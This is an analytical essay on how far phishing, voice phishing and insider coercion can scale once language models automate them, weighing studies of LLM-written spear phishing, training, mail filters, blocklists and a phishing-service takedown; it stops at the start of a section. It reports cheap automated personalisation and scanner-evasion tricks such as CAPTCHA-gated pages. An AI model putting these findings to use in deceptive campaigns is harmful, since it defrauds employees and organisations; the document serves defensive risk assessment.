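# How far credential theft and insider coercion can scale, and which defenses limit them

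## The steps from a message to a loss, and what a ceiling means

Credentials are the passwords, codes, keys and other proofs of identity that computer systems accept at login, and credential theft is stealing them. Insider coercion is the use of threats, or more loosely bribes, to make people misuse access they hold legitimately. Someone who misuses access this way, willingly or under pressure, is an insider. Criminals use both methods to get into organizations and then extort money from them. Both methods used to need a person to write the message, make the call and keep up the conversation. Automated systems can now do that work for cents per message, which raises the question of how much access and money attackers could get worldwide once labor no longer limits them.

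In an ordinary case, a payroll clerk gets an email with a link to a document that needs a signature. The link leads to a page that looks like the company's login page but belongs to the attacker, and the clerk types in a user name and password. The attacker enters both at the real page, copies whatever personnel files the clerk's account can open, and writes to the company's managers, threatening to publish the files unless they pay.

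The email is phishing, a deceptive message meant to make the recipient open a link, give up a credential or run something. If the attacker writes it specifically for this clerk, using information about the clerk, it is spear phishing. The same deception by telephone is voice phishing. Many employers use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof at login besides the password, such as a six-digit code or a tap on a phone prompt. After login, the clerk's browser holds a session token, a record that keeps the clerk logged in, so an attacker who copies the token may need neither the password nor the code. Account recovery, often run by a help desk, restores access for people who lose their password or phone, but it can also let in an impostor. Finally, the company decides whether to pay. The payment rate is the share of extortion victims who do.

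Real cases often show only part of the sequence. According to Digital Watch's *Phishing attack on Starbucks employee portal exposes nearly 900 workers*, attackers led Starbucks employees to imitations of the company's staff portal and got into 889 accounts in January and February 2026. SC Media, relaying research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fuller sequence, in which callers from the group known as BlackFile pose as the IT help desk, collect passwords and one-time codes on false login pages, and then demand seven-figure ransoms from retail and hospitality companies.

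### Yield as a product

Yield is what a campaign obtains, and the word needs a unit each time: working logins, organizations entered, or money paid. In money, the yield of a phishing campaign is

Y = N × d × o × c × a × v

- N is the number of messages sent.
- d is the share delivered.
- o is the share of delivered messages whose link the recipient opens, usually called the click rate.
- c is the share of those recipients who go on to give up a credential.
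- a is the share of those credentials that open an account.
- v is the average value of an opened account to the attacker.

Without v, the formula gives the number of logins. Each share applies to what survived the previous step, so the product is exact if every number comes from the same campaign. In practice, the numbers rarely do. Using values for o from office workers in a training exercise and for a from an email provider's customers, for example, assumes that the two groups behave alike.

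As an invented example of how the product behaves, suppose an attacker sends a million messages. A tenth get past the filters, 2% of recipients open the link, a quarter of those type a password, and a fifth of the passwords work, so the attacker gets 100 accounts. If everyone who received the message opened the link and typed a password, the attacker would get 20,000. That 200-fold gain, equal to 1/(o × c), is the largest that better persuasion could bring at these two steps. If employers also changed how login works so that only one password in 10,000 opened an account, the attacker would get 10 accounts, a tenth of the original yield.

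A ceiling is an upper limit on yield set by something other than the attacker's skill at persuasion. Because o and c cannot exceed 1, Y can never exceed N × d × a × v. If one of those factors is close enough to zero, it keeps Y low, but how close it must be depends on N. An attacker who can send a thousand times as many messages makes up for a share a thousand times smaller, as long as there are new people to write to. The number of employees and accounts is limited, and sending more messages to the same person does not add new targets.

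Persuasion raises o and c directly. It can help a little with d, though filters also look at senders and links. It affects a only in part, because a depends both on whether a person approves a prompt or reads out a code and on what the login system will accept. The factor v depends mostly on what the account can reach and on where one stops counting losses. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study that pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, puts the typical asking price among criminals at about $700 for access through an ordinary account and about $1,300 for an administrator's. The median ransom paid was $139,875. One such ransom would just cover the price of 200 ordinary accounts. This suggests that most purchased accounts never lead to a payment, but only weakly, since buyers have other costs and the two figures come from different data.

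### Perfect persuasion

Nobody knows how persuasive automated systems will become, so a defense should not depend on guessing correctly. We can avoid the guess by assuming perfect persuasion, meaning that every person contacted does what the attacker asks, whether that is opening the link, typing the password, approving the prompt or reading out the code. This sets o, c and the human part of a to 1, so only the remaining terms can limit the loss.

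The assumption is less extreme than it sounds, because an attacker needs only one employee to enter an organization. If each employee complies independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k employees does is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 5% and the attacker calls 50 employees, that chance is 92%. Automation lets attackers make many calls, so even mediocre calls can come close to what perfect calls would achieve against a single company.

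NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's technical standard for login, uses nearly the same idea. It defines phishing resistance as the ability of a login protocol to keep secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person logging in). Phishing-resistant MFA uses a cryptographic key that works only with the real site, such as a passkey or a security key. Codes typed by hand do not qualify, because a fake page can pass them on to the real one.

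The assumption of total compliance also covers help-desk employees. If one agent can reset a login based on a phone call alone, even the strongest key adds no ceiling. Managers who pay a ransom, however, know they are dealing with criminals, so measured payment rates are a better guide to that step than the assumption is.

Two security companies have described attacks on themselves that come close to the test. In March 2025 a senior employee of Sophos clicked a link in a false DocuSign email, entered a password on an imitation Office 365 page and approved the MFA prompt. According to Sophos's *INC-2025-003* (2025), the attacker then held a valid session for 54 minutes, until the company revoked it. During that time the company's access rules kept the attacker out of its corporate services. The attacker reached the portal for enrolling devices but could not register one, because the account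 lacked the permission. Every human factor was 1 for this employee, but the value of the account was roughly zero.

Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* (2026) relays ReliaQuest's account of a phone attack in August 2026. Callers posing as a named member of the company's security team tried several employees, and one gave a password and approved the prompt. The callers could then view a dashboard of applications but could not open any of them, because the company's systems blocked devices that were not already trusted. The extortion group ShinyHunters disputes this account and posted screenshots that appear to show an employee's single sign-on account. ReliaQuest concedes that the attackers saw that account, so the disagreement is over whether they got any further. Both stories come from the companies attacked, which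 sell security, and a company has more reason to publish an attack that its access rules stopped than one that got through. The two cases show that such a ceiling can exist, but not how often it does.

### The insider route

An insider needs no false login page, and a key that works only with the genuine site is no obstacle to someone who is supposed to be using it. This route has its own product:

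Z = M × g × h × u

Here M is the number of people approached, g the share who agree or give way, h the access each of them holds, counted in the same unit as the yield, and u the share whose misuse goes undetected for long enough to matter. Perfect persuasion sets g to 1, which leaves the access each person holds and the chance of getting caught as the remaining limits. It also slightly lowers the chance of getting caught, because employees who turn down a bribe may report it, and under perfect persuasion nobody turns one down.

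At the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for example, criminals bribed overseas customer support agents to hand over customer records, then demanded $20 million for keeping quiet (Fortune, 2025). Coinbase instead offered the same sum as a reward for turning them in. The agents could reach addresses, identity documents and partial bank details, but no login credentials or wallets, and the stolen records covered fewer than 1% of the customers active in a month. So h was small in one sense but not in another, because the records helped criminals pose as Coinbase staff when they contacted customers, as Fortune found two weeks later. Insider leaks can therefore raise o and c in the phishing product.

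### Why the factors are hard to measure

The same Fortune article cites a person familiar with the incident who said that the hackers had also gone after other outsourcing firms, in some cases successfully. It is unknown how many support agents they approached at those firms or at Coinbase. The Starbucks figure of 889 accounts likewise lacks the number of messages sent. Crime records cover only attacks that succeeded and that somebody noticed, so N and M are usually missing, and without them we can't calculate a success rate. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to mistake a share of recorded breaches for the chance of an attack. Ransomware, in which attackers typically lock up a victim's data and demand payment, appeared in 48% of the breaches. That doesn't mean an organization faces a 48% chance of an attack, because the data omit attacks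 that failed or that nobody detected or reported.

Researchers fill the gap with simulations, in which an employer sends its own staff harmless imitation phishing messages and counts the clicks. The number of messages sent is known, but they usually bypass the filters a real message would have to pass, and someone who clicks may not go on to give up a credential. There is also little data on newer kinds of deception. Verizon had data from 8,395 simulated email campaigns but only 35 conducted by phone call or text message.

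Estimates of the money lost are even less reliable. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft, shows how a few answers can distort the surveys behind most loss estimates of the time. If 1,000 people answer a survey meant to represent 200 million, each dollar of claimed loss adds $200,000 to the national estimate, so one person who claims to have lost $7,500 to phishing adds $1.5 billion. Such errors do not cancel out, because people can overstate a loss by any amount but cannot report one below zero. In a 2006 US government survey of about 5,000 people, the analysts threw out two answers that would have tripled the total.

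Survey estimates also depend on who responds. If victims are five times as likely to respond as everyone else, a survey of a rare crime overstates its frequency by a factor of about five. Surveys can also undercount, because extortion victims who pay quickly and say nothing may never be included. Tracing real cases and payments eliminates invented answers but not this selection bias. In one set of 400 ransomware cases that Verizon examined, 31% of the victims paid. Among victims whose names the criminals had published, the figure was about 9% for the median group, partly because quick payers may stay off such lists and partly because criminals may invent entries.

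Losses are also very uneven. Among the complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center had referred to law enforcement, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median $575. Florêncio and Herley calculate that, under the standard model of such skewed quantities, the top 1% of victims would bear 78% of the total. An average for v then depends mostly on a few very large losses, and a defense that protects ordinary accounts but doesn't prevent those few losses could leave the total amount lost almost unchanged.

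### These routes among all break-ins

Verizon's report, the broadest current count of how attackers get in, covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. A breach is an incident in which data is confirmed to have been disclosed to someone unauthorized. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, phishing in 16%, credential abuse (logging in with credentials already stolen) in 13% and pretexting in 6%. In pretexting, the attacker keeps up an invented role in a live exchange. Verizon counts voice phishing as pretexting.

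The three routes that rely on people and passwords thus started at most 35% of the breaches, about as many as software flaws did alone. This figure understates the role of stolen credentials, because attackers also use them once inside. Credential abuse appears at some stage in 39% of cases. The shares leave out employees' mistakes and deliberate misuse, so they don't measure the threat from insiders. Misuse of legitimate access made up about 3% of all breaches in Verizon's separate classification.

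Other counts differ because security companies mostly count incidents among their own customers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on the Google-owned incident-response firm's 2025 investigations, and SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's figures for break-ins to cloud services alone.

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 31% | 32% | 6% |
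| Phishing (email only at Mandiant) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Pretexting or voice phishing | 6% | 11% | 23% |

The categories do not match exactly, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that Mandiant's overall shares include only investigations that identified a way in. Even so, the shares vary so widely that phone calls are a minor route in some sets of cases and the leading route in others.

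Phishing's share of breaches was 16% two years in a row, which Verizon takes as a hint that AI has not made phishing more successful against organizations. The share cannot settle this either way, because a constant share of a growing total means more phishing breaches, but the total grew partly because Verizon collected data more widely. The data also stop before the strongest models of 2026 appeared. Verizon notes the growing use of AI in 2026 to find and exploit software flaws. If that continues, phishing's share could fall in the next count even as phishing deceives more people.

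## How often people act on a deceptive message

In simulated phishing campaigns, the click rate (o in the yield formula) ranges from under 2% to over 50%, depending on the subject of the message, who receives it and how the test is designed.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a series of such campaigns at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. During 2023 the hospital sent 19,789 employees one message a month for eight months, drawn from ten stock templates. Each employee received a random selection of templates in random order, so differences in results between templates don't simply reflect who received them.

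In the median exercise, about 10% of recipients clicked, but the rate varied about seventeenfold with the subject of the message. Fewer than 2% clicked on notices about a suspended account or a login problem. About 9% clicked on links to shared documents, 19% on a traffic ticket, 28% on a new dress code and 31% on a change to the vacation policy. Only 8% clicked on a message about insurance enrollment, about a quarter of the rate for the vacation message, although both concerned employee benefits.

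In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the end of the eight months 56% had clicked at least once. About 26% had clicked at least twice and 3.5% at least four times. Hundreds of people ignored seven messages and then clicked on the eighth. Even if the hospital had stopped everyone who clicked in the first month from clicking again, it would have reached only about a sixth of those who eventually clicked.

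### Messages written for one recipient

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested messages that software wrote separately for each person, unlike the hospital's templates, which went out to thousands of people unchanged. The study covered the 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. A web search for the employee's email address turned up some public information for 4,010 of them. Language models, the software behind chatbots, condensed that information into a profile of each person and wrote a message to match, typically a conference invitation or a proposal to collaborate.

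The researchers sent automated messages of this kind to 3,310 people. A senior researcher did the same job by hand for another 100, with five minutes for reading and two for writing for each person. Everyone else got either a generic password-reset notice written by a person or a generic survey invitation written by a language model.

| Message | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
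| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a language model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personal, automated | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personal, written by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

People acted on the two generic messages at a combined rate of 3.9%. The paper gives a rate of 10.0% for the automated personal messages, counting all messages sent, including those that never arrived.

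A language model did no better than a person at writing generic phishing emails. This may help explain why Verizon saw no sign of AI making phishing more successful, even though AI-assisted text in malicious emails has doubled, according to Mimecast, an email security company citing Verizon's report. If attackers mostly use the models to write the same generic emails faster, the click rate should not change.

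Personalization raised the click rate, but by less than the full difference between 3.9% and 10%. Most of the generic mail went to employees with no public information, who were less likely to click on any message. Some of their accounts may have been dormant. The researchers also sent generic mail to 600 people who did have public information, and 5.9% of those who received it clicked. The click rate for personal messages was about 1.8 times as high as for that group. Part of this difference may come from the subject of the messages. One of the generic messages was a password reset, the kind of lure that did worst at the hospital, while the personal ones offered things academics might want.

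The employees with the most public information clicked least, at 6.3%, compared with 12.7% for those with little information and 12.1% for those with a moderate amount. Czybik and colleagues suspect this is because the software paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details when it had more material, so its messages fitted the person less well. Their measurements support this only slightly. The typical message carried over 17% of the words in the profile for people with the most information, and 18% for the others. People with a large public presence may also be warier of strangers' emails, but they clicked on generic mail as often as people with the least information did (10 of 183 in each group).

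A survey of 180 American workers supports the idea that fit matters more than quantity. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked each worker about their job and had a language model write phishing messages that used more or fewer of those details. Workers chose to open the link in 32% of cases when the model knew only their workplace, and in 43% when it also knew their name, title, duties, a coworker and a shared project. They found messages believable when the details matched their routine and suspicious when the details were wrong or vague. One participant, for example, doubted a message about lesson plans because the job involved none. The participants knew that every message was fake and only said what they would do, so the percentages don't carry over to a real inbox, though the direction of the effect probably does.

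Personalization is also cheap. Czybik and colleagues estimate that preparing all 4,010 messages cost about $120, or three cents a message and just under 30 cents a click. Web searches accounted for $20, and 50 hours on a graphics processor, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, for about $100. Each click gained over sending the same people generic mail cost about 66 cents. The researcher who wrote messages by hand spent 29 minutes per click. The $120 covers only searching and writing, and an attacker has other expenses.

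### Why a similar test found 54%

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, ran a much smaller experiment with a far higher result. They recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities and split them at random into four groups of about 25. Existing spam, lightly edited, drew clicks from 12% of recipients. A message written by human experts drew clicks from 54%, as did fully automated personal messages, and automated messages that a person could correct before sending drew clicks from 56%.

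Much of the gap between 10% and 54% probably comes from recruitment. The employees in Braunschweig had not volunteered and had other work to do, whereas Heiding's participants had signed up to receive what the researchers called "targeted marketing emails" in return for a $5 gift card or donation. They had also given their university and field of work, which made it easy for the software to find the right person, and it built an accurate and sufficient profile in 88% of cases. Many were students, and some said afterwards that they had been looking for the kind of research position the message offered.

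A week before the first message, the university had also announced a phishing exercise, sent out training material and told staff to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues regard their 10% as a lower bound because an earlier field experiment found that people clicked more when nobody had warned them.

The studies also used different models. The Braunschweig team ran small open models on its own hardware, partly to protect employees' data, while Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the stronger commercial models of 2024. When the Braunschweig team tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than the local models had.

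Mail filtering does not explain the gap. The university whitelisted the Braunschweig messages so that its filter would let them through, which, if anything, should have raised the click rate. In the smaller experiment the messages had to get past ordinary filters, and any that landed in spam would have lowered the 54%.

Chance doesn't explain the difference from the Braunschweig rate either, although the small groups leave the true rate very uncertain. The 54% is 14 of 26 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 71%, and even the low end is more than three times the Braunschweig rate. The 12% in the comparison group is only three people, with an interval of 4% to 29%, so the experiment can't precisely measure how much personalization added.

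The two experiments' results also seem to conflict on whether people still write better phishing than software. In Braunschweig, the researcher's messages drew more than twice as many clicks as the automated ones, but in Heiding's test the experts and the software tied. The tie is weaker evidence that the software has human-level skill than it sounds, because Heiding's experts sent their whole group one message about an interdisciplinary research project, while the researcher in Braunschweig wrote a new message for each recipient. A formatting mistake also changed how the link looked in 11 of the experts' 24 emails. Of the people who received the faulty version, 72% clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%).

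There seems to be little reason to treat the researcher's 24.2% as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do. It reflects seven minutes of one person's effort per message, and an impersonal notice about vacation policy did better at the hospital. Rates can also go above 54%. In an earlier experiment by Heiding and others, which the Braunschweig paper summarizes, messages that people wrote using psychological techniques drew clicks from up to 79% of recipients. All the models in these tests are about two years old, and attackers can now use much stronger ones. Because software can write any number of messages, attackers can also try many subjects and keep the ones that work. At the hospital, the choice of subject made far more difference than personalization did in Braunschweig.

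### Phone calls and text messages

In the 35 simulations by phone call or text message in Verizon's data, the median success rate was 40% higher than by email. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), an announcement from a company that supplied some of the data, gives the rates as 2% by phone or text and 1.4% by email, a difference of only 0.6 percentage points. Both rates are far below the hospital's 10%. Companies choose how difficult to make their exercises, so a median across thousands of them may reflect typical exercises more than what a determined attacker could achieve.

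An experiment with automated calls produced much higher rates in a much more artificial setting. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) connected a language model to speech software and had it phone 240 paid participants playing employees of an invented company. The system tried to get them to reveal information their role required them to protect. Overall, 52% revealed it. The share was 77% among participants who had heard nothing about the risk and 33% among those given the strongest warning.

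Unlike the email tests, this one measured whether people gave something up, which is closer to c in the yield formula than to o. But the secrets were made up, nobody's job was at risk, and the participants knew they were taking part in a study. Figueiredo and colleagues caution against applying the rates directly to real calls. The test did show that software could hold such a conversation in 2024, at a cost of between 50 cents and $1.16 per successful call. Two in three participants found the conversation realistic.

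APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, reports in *Trends Report Q2 2026* (2026) that voice phishing rose by 20% and phishing by text message by 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026.

### The chance of at least one click

For an attacker who only needs a way into an organization, the average click rate p matters less than the chance that at least one of k recipients clicks, which is again 1 − (1 − p)^k.

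With 100 recipients, the generic Braunschweig messages (p = 3.9%) would draw at least one click 98% of the time. Raising p to 10%, the rate for automated personal messages, increases that chance only slightly, to over 99.99%. The same change raises the chance from 55% to 88% with 20 recipients, and from 18% to 41% with five. Automated personalization therefore makes the most difference for small organizations, where a generic campaign would often get no clicks.

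The formula also gives the number of recipients an attacker would need for a 95% chance of at least one click:

| Message | Click rate | Recipients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, suspended account | 1.8% | 165 |
| Braunschweig, generic | 3.9% | 76 |
| Braunschweig, automated personal | 10% | 29 |
| Braunschweig, written by a researcher | 24.2% | 11 |
| Hospital, vacation policy | 30.8% | 9 |
| Heiding's volunteers, automated personal | 54% | 4 |

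Even the least successful message in the table needs only 165 recipients, fewer people than work at many hospitals, universities and government offices.

Recipients are not fully independent, because colleagues warn each other and a security team that spots one message may delete the rest. The formula therefore overstates the attacker's chance of success, but it takes a lot of dependence to change the result. If 100 recipients amounted to only 20 independent chances, the attacker would still succeed 55% of the time with generic mail and 88% with personal mail.

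The same formula applies to repeated messages to one person, and the hospital's data can be used to check it. With a 10% click rate and eight messages, the chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. The hospital observed 56%. The match is partly luck, because 10% is the median rate across exercises, while the mean across all messages was about 12.7%. With the mean, the formula gives 66%, or about 64% after allowing for employees who weren't there for all eight months. The observed figure is lower because some employees were more likely to click than others. Their repeat clicks raised the mean without increasing the number of employees who clicked at least once. When an attacker writes once to each of many people, these differences slightly help the attacker, since one very susceptible employee is enough.

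Getting a click is therefore not what limits an attack on a large organization. An attacker who can get mail delivered can count on somebody opening the link, and could do so before language models existed. The click rate still matters when success is measured by the number of working logins obtained, because that number grows in proportion to it.

People who click may also not go on to enter a password. Ho and colleagues note that their results might have differed if they had counted people who entered credentials, and the other two email experiments didn't measure that step either. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to money, so they used the rate at which visitors to legitimate online businesses become customers, a median of 2.35%. If that rate applied to phishing, an attacker with 100 recipients and a 10% click rate would have only a 21% chance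 of a payoff, and would need about 1,000 recipients to reach 90%. Online shoppers are a doubtful stand-in for phishing victims, but the example shows how much the attacker's chance of a payoff depends on what happens after the click.

### Training and reporting

Employers usually respond to these click rates with training, and the hospital study mainly tested whether that training works. Ho and colleagues compared five groups of employees. In four of them, employees who clicked were sent to a page that explained the trick. The page was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and it gave either general advice or advice about the message they had just fallen for. The fifth group saw only an error page.

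Averaged over all the messages, trained employees clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the comparison group. In the formula, a 1.7-point drop from the hospital's mean rate of 12.7% would lower the chance of at least one click among 20 recipients from 93% to 90%, and would make no visible difference among 100 recipients. The hospital also required a general security course every year, and employees who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

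One reason is that people hardly looked at the material. They closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the format, and completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who started one and left, but they may have been more careful to begin with. People who completed several text-only sessions clicked more, but only those who kept clicking had the chance to complete several.

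Other randomized trials also found a small benefit at best. According to Ho and colleagues, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed 14,000 employees of a large organization for 15 months and found that those who received this kind of training clicked more often than those who did not. A smaller study by Lain and other colleagues two years later found a slight improvement. However, people who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures improved just as much, which suggests that the improvement came from the reminder rather than the lesson.

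One point in training's favor is that the hospital had no truly untrained group. Everyone there had to take the yearly course, and even the error page may have tipped off some of those who saw it, so the hospital's figures show only what a little more training adds. Ho and colleagues say the 2022 study's comparison group had received no training, so this limitation doesn't apply there. Timing could matter too. Participants in the telephone experiment heard warnings as part of the same exercise, and the strongest warnings cut disclosure from 77% to 33%, a far larger effect than any at the hospital. But an employer can't arrange for a warning to arrive just before each attack.

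The better argument for training is that trials should measure reports rather than clicks, because an employee who reports a suspicious message can protect everyone else who received it, including those who would have clicked. The 2022 study that found training harmful also found that some employees report phishing quickly. Ho and colleagues accept that this could be an effective defense against mass mailings, but they did not test whether training makes people report more or faster. The security company DomainTools summarizes Verizon's 2025 report as suggesting that teaching people how to report has a positive effect, even though click rates remain a concern.

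The formula for the chance of at least one click also gives the chance of at least one report, so sending a message to more people helps the defender by making a report more likely. If 3% of recipients report a message, the chance of at least one report is 46% with 20 recipients and 95% with 100. Personal messages may weaken this defense. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, people chose to report about 25% of the messages that named only their workplace, but about 16% of the most detailed ones. The rate fell because more people chose to open the link in the detailed messages, and more of those who didn't open it chose to delete the message instead of reporting it. If actual reporting also fell by a third, from 3% to 2%, the chance of at least one report would drop to 33% with 20 recipients and 87% with 100.

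When someone reports a personalized message, the security team also has less to search for, because no two recipients have the same text. The messages may still share a sender. In Braunschweig the software chose from a short list of invented senders, and Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have caught the campaign by the senders' names. That would have required someone to report a message and the security team to act on the report before the attacker used a stolen password.

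## Filtering, takedown and the supply of stolen passwords

Several defenses can stop an attack even when the recipient is deceived. Mail filters block messages on arrival or remove them from inboxes later, which lowers d, the share delivered. Once someone identifies the false login page, browsers warn people who try to open it, and the company hosting it may take it offline. A company that learns whose password the attacker has can reset the account, which lowers a, the share of stolen credentials that open an account. These steps all take time, so how much harm they prevent depends on how quickly the attacker works.

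### From the first visit to the last

The best measurement of the whole sequence is several years old. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tracked phishing sites that imitated one large financial services company from October 2018 through September 2019. Many such sites load images or scripts from the real company's servers, or send victims to the real site after taking their details. Both actions left records in the company's logs. If a visitor had used the real site before, the company could often link the record to a customer account through an identifier in the browser, then check whether that account later suffered fraud.

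The logs held 19.4 million records from 404,628 phishing addresses. Automated scanners produced 3.8 million of the records, and identifiable customers produced 4.8 million. The rest came from visitors the company couldn't identify, some of whom were probably attackers testing their own pages. The 4.8 million figure counts records, though the paper's abstract gives it as the number of victims. The average victim loaded 2.43 pages, so the number of people may have been closer to two million.

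Oest and colleagues timed each attack from its detection, the moment when a list of known phishing sites first included the address. The averages were:

| Event | Time from detection |
|---|---|
| First visit, probably the attacker's own test | 9 h 42 min before |
| First victim's visit | 8 h 44 min before |
| Browser warnings reach full effect | about 7 h after |
| Last victim's visit | 12 h 26 min after |

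The average attack lasted about 21 hours from first victim to last, and 63% of victims had visited before anyone listed the site. Blocking the page in every browser at the moment of detection would have protected only the other 37%. An attacker could make up for that loss by sending 1.6 times as many messages.

The warnings themselves worked well. To isolate their effect, Oest and colleagues tracked the share of victims whose browsers had built-in warnings. By this measure, attacks were 72% as effective one hour after detection as just before it, 44% after two hours, and at most 10% after seven.

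Finding phishing sites took longer than getting them onto blocklists once they were reported. For *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) built 2,862 harmless imitations of phishing sites and reported them to the browsers' blocklists themselves. Simple sites were listed in as little as 55 minutes on average. Sites that used common tricks to hide from scanners took up to 2 hours and 58 minutes and were up to 19% less likely to be listed at all, and one kind of trick kept sites off the lists entirely. In the real attacks, nine of the sixteen hours between the first victim and fully effective warnings passed before anyone had found the site. Victims' reports were no quicker, with the first reaching the company an average of 9.6 hours after the first email went out.

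### How many visitors lost money

Of the identifiable customers who visited a phishing page, 7.42% later had a fraudulent transaction on their account. This rate is a better basis for estimating how often a click leads to a payoff than the 2.35% that Heiding and colleagues took from online shopping. With 100 recipients and a 10% click rate, the higher figure raises the attacker's chance of at least one payoff from 21% to 52%. For a 90% chance, the attacker would need about 310 recipients instead of about 1,000.

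The figure could be too high or too low. Some of these customers might have suffered fraud anyway, through a password stolen elsewhere. But the company saw fraud only on its own systems, and it secured some accounts before the attackers used them. The visitors were also customers of a financial company, whose accounts are easier to turn into money than an office worker's email.

A small share of attacks drew most of the victims. When Oest and colleagues grouped addresses by domain, attacks lasted 13.6 days on average, and the largest 10% drew 89% of the visits by identifiable customers. The top 20 alone drew 24%, and the largest stayed active for 259 days on a hacked website. The 21-hour figure therefore describes a typical phishing page, but most victims went to sites run by attackers who kept going much longer. These attackers showed scanners a harmless page, made visitors solve a puzzle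 first, or gave each visitor a separate address. When the researchers reported such sites, the attackers had often moved to a new address before the old one appeared on blocklists.

The method also covered only about 39% of the phishing hostnames known to have targeted the company, because phishing sites that load nothing from the company's real site and never send visitors there leave no record. If the attackers behind those sites were more careful in other ways too, the averages make the defenses look faster than they were.

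### Taking down a phishing service

Many attackers rent their tools, so removing one supplier can affect thousands of campaigns at once. Tycoon2FA was a subscription phishing service that captured passwords and session tokens as victims logged in. According to Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), the service has been linked to nearly 100,000 compromised organizations since 2023 and at its peak accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked each month.

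In early March 2026 Microsoft led an operation against the infrastructure of the phishing service Tycoon2FA. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) puts phishing emails linked to the service at 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 and 1.2 million in June 2026, a drop of 92%. No other service had replaced it at that scale by the end of June.

The effect on phishing as a whole is harder to see. Microsoft detected 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter, or about 2.5 billion a month. If the monthly total was similar in 2025, Tycoon2FA's 15.1 million made up about 0.6% of it, so the 62% must refer to a much narrower category.

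One of Tycoon2FA's specialties was phishing pages hidden behind a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out automated scanners. Emails leading to such pages fell from nearly 12 million in March to 2.2 million in June, while Tycoon2FA's share of the pages fell from 41% to 12%. If those shares hold for the emails too, CAPTCHA phishing unrelated to Tycoon2FA also fell by almost three quarters, which the takedown doesn't obviously explain. The takedown crippled Tycoon2FA for months, but Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that CAPTCHA phishing had recovered by the third quarter and that phishing by email rose sharply at the end of September.

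### Filters and machine-written mail

Published figures on current mail filters don't give d directly. Microsoft has compared its Defender filter with rival products every quarter since July 2025. *Latest Microsoft Defender email security benchmarking insights* (Lefferts, 2026) presents the September edition. In the June edition, Microsoft (2026) reported that between February and April Defender missed 59% fewer serious threats before delivery than the next-best product. The comparison counts misses per 1,000 users but doesn't give the number of malicious messages sent, so the share that got through can't be calculated.

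Microsoft also credits Defender with 96% of the malicious mail removed after delivery. This appears to be a share of the messages that some product eventually caught, so it leaves out any that nobody recognized as malicious. Microsoft is testing its own product, and *Prevention Before the Inbox*, from its competitor Check Point, objects that one of the comparisons gave Check Point no credit for mail it had blocked before delivery. The June edition doesn't separate mail written by language models from other mail.

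Laboratory studies of how well filters catch phishing emails written or reworded by language models have had mixed results. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier finding that Gmail's filter, Proofpoint and the open-source filter SpamAssassin became substantially less accurate when a language model reworded phishing emails. One possible reason, given in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), is that generated phishing is worded more like genuine mail than older phishing is.

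In contrast, *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that a trained detector worked well on generated messages. But the test used only 88 messages, which the researchers picked from about 300 because many of the others weren't convincing phishing. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 56 studies, tests ten detectors and concludes that researchers need to evaluate defenses across different models and ways of using them. A detector that works on one model's output may not work on another's.

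These studies mostly concern the text of a message. A real filter can also use the sender's history, the link and the server the message came from, so a large loss of accuracy on text could mean a smaller loss in practice. Some fraudulent emails also contain almost no text. In business email compromise, the attacker poses as an executive or business partner to get money or documents. About 90% of the opening messages that Microsoft saw in the second quarter were generic ones that a real colleague might also send, such as asking whether the recipient was at their desk.

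Stricter filters also risk blocking more genuine email. Microsoft screens 5.2 billion emails a day, according to its annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026). At that rate, the 7.6 billion phishing emails it detected in the second quarter were about 1.6% of the mail it screened. A filter that blocked one in a thousand genuine messages would stop about five million a day.

### Whether volume gives a campaign away

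Even when software varies the text of every message, as in Braunschweig, the messages may share other features that give the campaign away.

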